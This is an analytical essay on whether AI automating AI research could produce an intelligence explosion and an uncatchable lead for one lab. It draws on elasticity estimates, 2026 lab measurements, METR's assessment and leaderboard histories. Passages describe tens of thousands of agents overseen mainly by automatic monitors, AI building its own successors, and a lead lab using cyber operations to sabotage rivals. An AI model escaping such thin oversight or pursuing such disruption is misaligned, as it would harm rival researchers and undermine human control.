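Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and chips. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, span 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Labs responding by using far more compute per employee would suggest that compute could replace researchers.

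Whitfill and Wu compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices and found an elasticity of 2.58 in their baseline model. On that estimate, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee. Chips and researchers would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop automated research from accelerating.

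Their other model uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. Testing a method in a tiny model doesn't always show how it will work in a lab's largest one, so they divide research compute by the compute needed to train the lab's largest models. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought cannot make up for a missing experiment.

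Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right, and their data can't show which is. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumption weakens the experiments model most, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments a lab can run at the same value throughout. Without variation in that number, a regression can't reveal much about how labs trade researchers for experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

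The baseline estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, though it stayed well above 1 when they left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data, which are the most reliable on wages. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but by their own reasoning an elasticity below 1 makes an explosion implausible.

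However, a lab does not need an explosion to gain a lead. With equal weights on compute and labour, an elasticity of 0.89 allows research to run roughly 300 times as fast before it reaches its ceiling. Compute would prevent endless acceleration in this case, but any rival lab would still be left far behind.

AI could also loosen the limit on experiments. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat the benefit of small tests as fixed, which assumes that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from them. If it is better, AI could achieve more research with the same chips than the second model predicts.

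### Returns to software research

Even with enough chips, researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists use a number called returns to software research, or *r*, to measure how quickly ideas become harder to find. This number is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is how much AI work a lab gets from a given amount of compute.

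Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency again, it must raise its total research effort by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress is steady. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and if *r* is 0.7 it takes about 35% longer. Starting from a first doubling of six months, the fifth takes six weeks when *r* is 2 and about twenty months when it is 0.7. A value above 1 therefore means acceleration, because each improvement gives the lab more than enough extra research to pay for the next.

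In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compared his estimate of *r* with earlier ones. Eth and Davidson had compared doubling times in several fields with the growth of research effort. Davidson and Houlden had used computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had used computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill had used vision and language models.

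| Study | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

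Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates also leave out the shortage of chips for experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill showed how much this can matter by assuming an elasticity of 1 and giving compute about two thirds of the weight. Under those assumptions, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 2, about 1.26, which cuts the effective returns to a third. An *r* of 1.89 becomes 0.63, and acceleration would require an *r* above 3, which is higher than every central estimate in the table.

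Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed direct experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and measuring how much less the teams with less compute discover. A lab could do this with its own staff, and researchers would learn more about the elasticity from it than from another regression on 27 observations.

### Better AI and more of it

Most models of this kind treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli pointed out that if this were literally true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

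Acceleration requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take on new ones quickly. If it takes on new tasks slowly, the work left to people limits the pace. If it doesn't become more efficient, the lab has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to measure capability. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and attributed a little under half of the growth to better software. From these figures he calculated returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, though with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

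The result for efficiency is less clear-cut. Tadepalli estimated that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives the 1.07 in the table. At that value, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last, so an acceleration would be almost imperceptible at first.

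Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. He warned that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

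His model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers and explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Including those shortages could only make an explosion less likely. The 49% is therefore best read as a result about ideas and labour, and it leaves open the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

### Gains that need larger models

The estimates also diverge because a new method can save more compute in a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. They trained both designs at many sizes and measured how well each predicted text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By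 contrast, the advantage of a newer training procedure over an older one seemed to stay the same at every size.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI argued that better data may account for most software progress, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of methods that work better in larger models. The transformer's benefit as measured today, for example, comes partly from chips that labs bought after it was invented. The number of chips would hardly change during a software intelligence explosion, so new methods would help less than past ones appear to have. Epoch also thought that some earlier studies had erred in the opposite direction by using estimates of software progress that were too low, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should.

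Methods that work only in large models also take more computing power to test. Josephson called this a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch. If the most important advances work only in large models, a million AI researchers can't find them by testing ideas on small ones.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson replied to the concern about inflated estimates. He agreed that accounting for the inflation lowers *r*, but thought the effect was small. In his hypothetical example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. To match the newer model with the 2025 methods, it would need 10²⁶ operations, so the 2026 methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 size, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. In the next comparison, the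 2026 methods become the baseline, and their further gains from size no longer count as new progress. Davidson guessed that labs compare methods every few months, which leaves little time for growth in compute to inflate the result.

This is a good reply to the claim that most measured progress is an illusion, but it leaves more doubt about whether *r* is above the threshold of 1. A gain of 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold lowers the measured growth rate, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter, so an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.9. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, but most estimates are close enough to 1 that a correction of this size can move *r* below the threshold.

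Tadepalli noted that published estimates of the rate of software progress differ by a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which compared models across many tests, estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. Replacing 2.5 with that figure in Tadepalli's calculation would raise *r* from 1.07 to about 2.1. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A method that reduces the computing needed to train a model doesn't always reduce the computing needed to run it, and the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the latter.

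More data of the same kind therefore won't settle the studies' disagreement. They differ on whether to count operations or experiments, whether to measure what it takes to train a model or to run one, and how much of a method's benefit to attribute to the chips it later ran on. They also extrapolate from a period when people did nearly all the research to one when people might do little of it.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

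In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in what models can do. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

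These statements are consistent because they concern different uses of compute. The 10²⁶ operations are the compute used to train one model. A better method lets a lab train a better model with the same compute, but to find that method, researchers test many ideas that don't work. Those tests also use compute, which isn't counted in the training compute of the model that benefits.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown far more than the computation used to train most of its models. In 2023 it planned a model that would take about 10²⁵ operations, and most of its 2026 models used less than ten times as much. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI, puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate about ninety times that of 2023. Much of that paid for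 serving customers, so the comparison doesn't reveal how much went to experiments, but it does show that the size of a single training run is a poor measure of how much compute a lab depends on.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that labs report how they divide their compute. If several labs did this regularly, their figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study, that the ratio of research to training compute is fixed.

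Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan and others, drew a conclusion closer to the compounding-lead claim. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that progress may accelerate as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. That is possible if experiments can stay small or the lab keeps buying chips for them. But it doesn't follow from the past importance of algorithms, because labs' research compute was also growing when they found those algorithms.

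Tadepalli made a similar point about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed most of a recent acceleration at the company to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argued that faster researchers give a lab a strong reason to buy more compute for them. Counting that extra compute reduced AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If he is right, automation and chips tend to grow together, and a lab that has automated its research still needs money to extend its lead.

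### Which limits weaken a lead

The 2026 paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate inputs, each of which can become a bottleneck. Lab leaders and their critics often don't make this distinction when they discuss "compute limits". A shortage of any of these inputs slows a lab's own research, so the leader gains less from its AI and rivals have more time to copy its findings. Scarce research compute therefore weakens the claim that a lead will compound.

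A shortage of compute for users, by contrast, slows the spread of AI without slowing research. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for research and 60 to serve customers, who would use 120 if they could. Half the demand goes unmet. If the lab moves another 20 units into research, its lead may grow faster while its customers get less. Slow adoption could then be partly a result of the race between labs, and it would not be evidence that the labs are staying close.

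Slow clinical trials and cautious institutions, which Amodei emphasised, are also constraints outside the lab. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't cover whether one lab will outrun the others.

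Unequal compute can keep a leader in front even if AI contributes nothing to research. You's estimate was that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If two labs started level and grew at those rates, the faster one would be spending about 2.4 times as much as the other after three years. If the faster-growing lab started out smaller, the same rates would help it catch up. Methods that work better in larger models add to the richer lab's advantage, because it gets more out of the same published idea. To outsiders, a lead that grew this way would look much like one that compounds through self-improvement, and a forecast that nobody will catch up could come true because of compute alone.

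Computing limits therefore do not easily reconcile the two claims, because if scarce research chips make change gradual, they also give a reason to doubt that a lead will compound. A lab leader can hold both claims by expecting change to be gradual because hospitals, regulators or customers are slow, but that explanation does not depend on computing limits.

### Whether slow effects give rivals time

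A harder objection to keeping both claims is that power over other people depends on what happens outside a laboratory. A company with brilliant models still needs customers, factories or allies before it can impose its will on others. If AI's effects arrive slowly, rivals may catch up before the leader has turned its research into power.

This objection can be strong because copying can shrink a lead quickly. If the leader that is a year and a half ahead returns to its old pace, and the follower closes half the remaining gap each year, the lead falls to about ten weeks after three years and less than three weeks after five. A leader that needs five years to build chip factories or a new fleet would finish with hardly any advantage left. The objection is weaker if the leader's research keeps accelerating, but a shortage of research compute makes that less likely.

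The best reply is that software and cyber operations face few physical delays. In an afternoon, a lab can make thousands of copies of a program that finds weaknesses in other programs. The program runs on existing computers, and its targets are already connected to the internet.

Slow institutions may even help an attacker. After someone writes a fix for a software weakness, every hospital, bank and ministry still has to install it. Organisations that take years to adopt a useful AI system may also take months to update their old software. In this case, slow diffusion makes a lead more dangerous because it delays the defence as well as the benefits.

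In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish between feedback loops and consider their implications for the distribution of power. A loop in software alone can run inside data centres that one company already controls. A loop that includes making more chips needs suppliers and manufacturers in several countries, and any of them can refuse to cooperate or can sell to a rival. Lasting industrial power requires something like the second loop, so the objection fully applies to it.

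Cyber operations also have limits. Militaries keep some of their most important systems off public networks, and victims can disconnect machines, restore them from backups and retaliate. An attack also reveals the weakness it used. Cyber skills help followers too. The leader should be better at defending itself, but a rival that steals the file containing the leader's model just once can close most of the gap overnight.

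Taking over an economy would probably take longer than most leads last, but the leader could begin disrupting a rival's experiments or corrupting its data within days. Each success would slow the rival's research and give the leader more time for everything that needs factories.

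## Measured research speed-ups, gaps between labs and economic effects, June to December 2026

Economists' models of automated research depend on numbers that only the labs have, and the labs began publishing some of them in 2026. Anthropic's figures suggest that its research has sped up considerably, while Google reported in October that its own had not.

### Anthropic's evidence in June

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Company leaders had cited figures of 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experiments.

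In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, a model then still in internal use, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial by METR, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In May, METR (2026) criticised a previous Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

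Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. But the test is good evidence that Claude outperforms people when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result.

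Claude's ability to choose a good direction is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

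With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. That seems unlikely at a leading lab. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

In one Anthropic experiment, a team of Claude agents ran almost all of a project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic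 sells.

Clark and Favaro described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because training can't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, they expected a company of 100 people to be increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. In the second, which they thought the evidence favoured, people still set the direction, but efficiency gains compound until 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their own successors and people mostly supervise and check them.

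These scenarios describe AI development as a whole, and Clark and Favaro did not predict which lab would lead in any of them. But they wrote that if one lab paused alone, the front-runner would change, which implies that the runner-up is close enough to take over.

They also wrote that achieving self-improvement "does not suggest an immediate change" in industrial production, social organisation or markets. This is a weaker claim than a forecast of slow change, because they also said they couldn't predict what would happen when fast research met the slower human world.

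### From more code to more research

Amdahl's law implies that faster coding can at most double the output of an engineer who spends half the day on code, if each result still needs the same amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, so either they found good uses for the extra code or much of it had little value.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase would mean if the code was as good as before. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, research output rises by a factor of

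8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The result only varies between about 2.75 and 2.9 as the elasticity of substitution between code and other work ranges from 0.5 to 2. If the two substitute poorly, coding must have become enormously faster to produce so much code, and researchers can spend the time they save on other work. A smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output if they substitute well.

Code quality matters more. In METR's trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's engineers were equally verbose, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and in Kwa's more detailed model, research output roughly doubles. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed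 with its assumptions.

That estimate measures researchers' productivity, but research also needs compute. Kwa cited Greenblatt's suggestion that overall progress depends on labour raised to the power of 0.55. On that formula, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In February, Amodei had estimated the overall gain from coding models at only 15 to 20%.

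### The September measurements

In September, Anthropic published measurements of how much AI research AI itself was doing, how well people could oversee AI agents, and how the company divided its compute. It hoped these would show the public how fast AI development was moving. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

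IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. It led less than 1% of the work in February. By August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

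A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. If every task took the same time and Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Any larger gain must come from tasks that people and Claude share. Claude also graded its own contribution, and outsiders can't inspect the records it used.

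Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reported that more than 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on research and engineering at Anthropic in August. People can't watch that many agents directly. IT之家 reported that automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and that about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. Anthropic devoted 6 to 12% of its compute to safety, depending on how it classified the research.

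### METR's assessment

METR examined Anthropic's claims from inside the company. From mid-August to late October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

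METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. On benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Over a year, Anthropic would gain about five weeks on a rival that had not sped up at the low end of that range, and almost two years at the high end.

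The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared METR's 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 and attributed the increase to newer, unreleased models. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

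METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. As Tadepalli argued, the AI share is smaller if one counts the extra research compute Anthropic bought for its faster researchers.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks that it could not publish. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict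 had reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could use its methods if they knew them, and that secrecy can delay this. The redactions are therefore weak evidence about leads, but they also make leads harder to measure.

METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration, but it measured performance on tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Further progress hardly shows on a benchmark where models already score close to 100%.

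### A doubling or a growing acceleration

Anthropic's estimates moved towards METR's during the year. In April it wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its progress. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher factor was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

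The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy, although it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. The company has to treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research and automation is a plausible reason. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

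Cotra estimated that researchers must become four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress at first. AI must then help more each month to maintain that pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. She guessed that labour productivity had now risen about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported informally. By simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if this gain kept compounding.

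The September measurements make a tenfold gain unlikely. Claude was at least a collaborator in a little over 90% of the work. If the remaining tenth took as long as before, research labour as a whole could go at most about ten times as fast, even if Claude made everything else instant. The gain could be larger if that tenth was mostly quick tasks, or if Claude helped with some of them in smaller ways.

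A doubling also does not establish that acceleration is compounding. METR compared the pace before October 2025 with the pace since. A lab that sped up once and then held a steady pace could produce the same result as one that sped up every month. Several more months of data would help distinguish the two.

An earlier acceleration shows why the cause matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of AI capability. Three measures showed acceleration, and two straight lines usually described them best, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. The change began in 2024, when AI was doing much less research than in 2026. Epoch could not rule out some upward-bending curves, and the three measures mainly cover mathematics and programming.

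### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

At the same time, AI wrote more than three quarters of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% by September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

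Google and Anthropic both used AI to write most of their code, but only Anthropic's research appeared to have doubled its pace. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast a lab's research is progressing, because it can approach 100% while people still decide what to build, wait for experiments and correct the results.

In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. His use of the term includes partial forms, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This does not contradict the October report, because AI's contribution to progress is a different quantity from a change in the pace of progress.

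Suppose each year's improvements take twice as much research effort as the previous year's. If AI doubles the effort a lab can put in, the lab progresses at the same pace as before. AI is still a major factor, because without it the lab would make only half as much progress. An index that compares this year's pace with last year's would show no change.

Release frequency is a third quantity. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release more often without improving faster if it divides the same gains into smaller steps. Kavukcuoglu may also have known about more recent work than the October report covered.

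Google's steady trend and METR's factor of 1.9 are not directly comparable, because the companies use different internal indexes. If they were, Anthropic would have gained about eleven months on Google within a year, which would be strong evidence for the second premise of the compounding-lead claim, that a speed-up stays with the lab that has it. METR's comparison with all developers also gave a much smaller acceleration. Public scores are a better way to check for a gap between the labs.

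### Changes of leader

Epoch AI publishes a dated index score for each major model, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2025, first place changed hands seven times.

| Date | New leader | Model | Score | Time the lab stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 125.8 | Nearly 12 months |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 6 weeks |
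| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 6 weeks |
| May 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | Under 4 months |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.4 | 7 months |
| April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 1 week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 146.8 | 7 months |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | Still first at the end of 2025 |

The count is approximate because the old and new leaders' margins of error overlap at every change. But the same three labs traded first place throughout, and none held it for a full year.

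The table shows how long followers took to match the score of each of five leading OpenAI models. These times measure how far behind the followers were, which rank alone does not show. The table includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| OpenAI model to match | Google | Anthropic | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months | 12 months | 16 months |
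| o1-mini, September 2024 | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 7 months | 7 months | Not by the end of 2025 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 months | Almost equal after 4 months | Not by the end of 2025 |

Reasoning models are a good test of how long a lab can keep a new method to itself. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than both, even though OpenAI had not published its training method. Anthropic and Google followed soon after. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted months, although the method accelerated the whole field.

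The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model varied too much to show a clear trend. In December 2024, o1 was about 11.5 points ahead. A month later, R1 reduced the gap to 3 points. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was almost 9 points ahead of the best open-weight model, which had only reached a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed eight months earlier. The gap grows while open-weight developers prepare their next release and shrinks when they publish it, so either side could find supporting evidence by choosing the right month.

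Measuring the lag between labs in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. Once both labs have doubled their pace, a six-month lag corresponds to twice as many capability points as before.

### The verdict on the 2023 forecast

Anthropic's 2023 deck predicted that nobody could catch up with the companies that had the best models of 2025 and 2026. If this was a forecast about a single leader, it has already failed. Anthropic had not been first on Epoch's index since April 2024, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The two indexes aren't interchangeable, but first place had clearly moved again.

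The more natural reading, that a small group would pull away from everyone else, has been more accurate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the strongest models in 2025 and still had them in late 2026. The best open-weight models, which were Chinese, remained some months behind.

But a lead of a few months is not "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The deck predicted both a stable group at the front and a gap that others could not close, and so far only the stable group has appeared. A newcomer could still get close as late as 2025. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4, about a point behind OpenAI's best model at the time.

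The forecast concerned the rounds of training after 2025 and 2026, most of which haven't happened yet. As of December 2026 it was unproven. There was weak evidence for a closed group of leading labs and little evidence for an unbridgeable gap. High costs would explain the group's stability at least as well as self-improvement would.

Anthropic's rise to first place fits both METR's finding that the company's research had accelerated and the older pattern in which each of the three labs leads for a while. The compounding-lead claim would be supported only if Anthropic stayed ahead through several rounds of releases while the other two fell further behind.

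Even that test couldn't rule out a hidden lead, because it would miss unreleased models, which matter most for the claim. A lab can use its best system internally for months before releasing it, so it may be speeding up its research with a model that no public index includes. A lab can also release early to look strong, which makes its public lead larger than its internal one.

They also can't test what happens once AI builds its successor without help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute in a "highly significant and fully autonomous" way to the key stages of training. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon. Amodei's warning of a runaway advantage is strongest for the stage when AI can build its successor alone. The close race up to 2026 is good evidence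 that partial automation does not quickly produce a runaway leader, but much weaker evidence about full automation.

### Effects outside the labs

In the wider economy, most change was gradual. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

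In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. AI could still have raised productivity without raising profits, since competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, and companies may spend money on new tools and training before they benefit. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a sudden economic break in 2026.

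Change was much faster in software. According to Anthropic, programmers submitted about a billion sets of code changes to GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they were submitting 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. In its first weeks of use in a security programme, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software. The main difficulty then became fixing them, which people could not do fast enough. Anthropic's leaders had predicted this pattern, in which progress is rapid until it reaches a slower human process.

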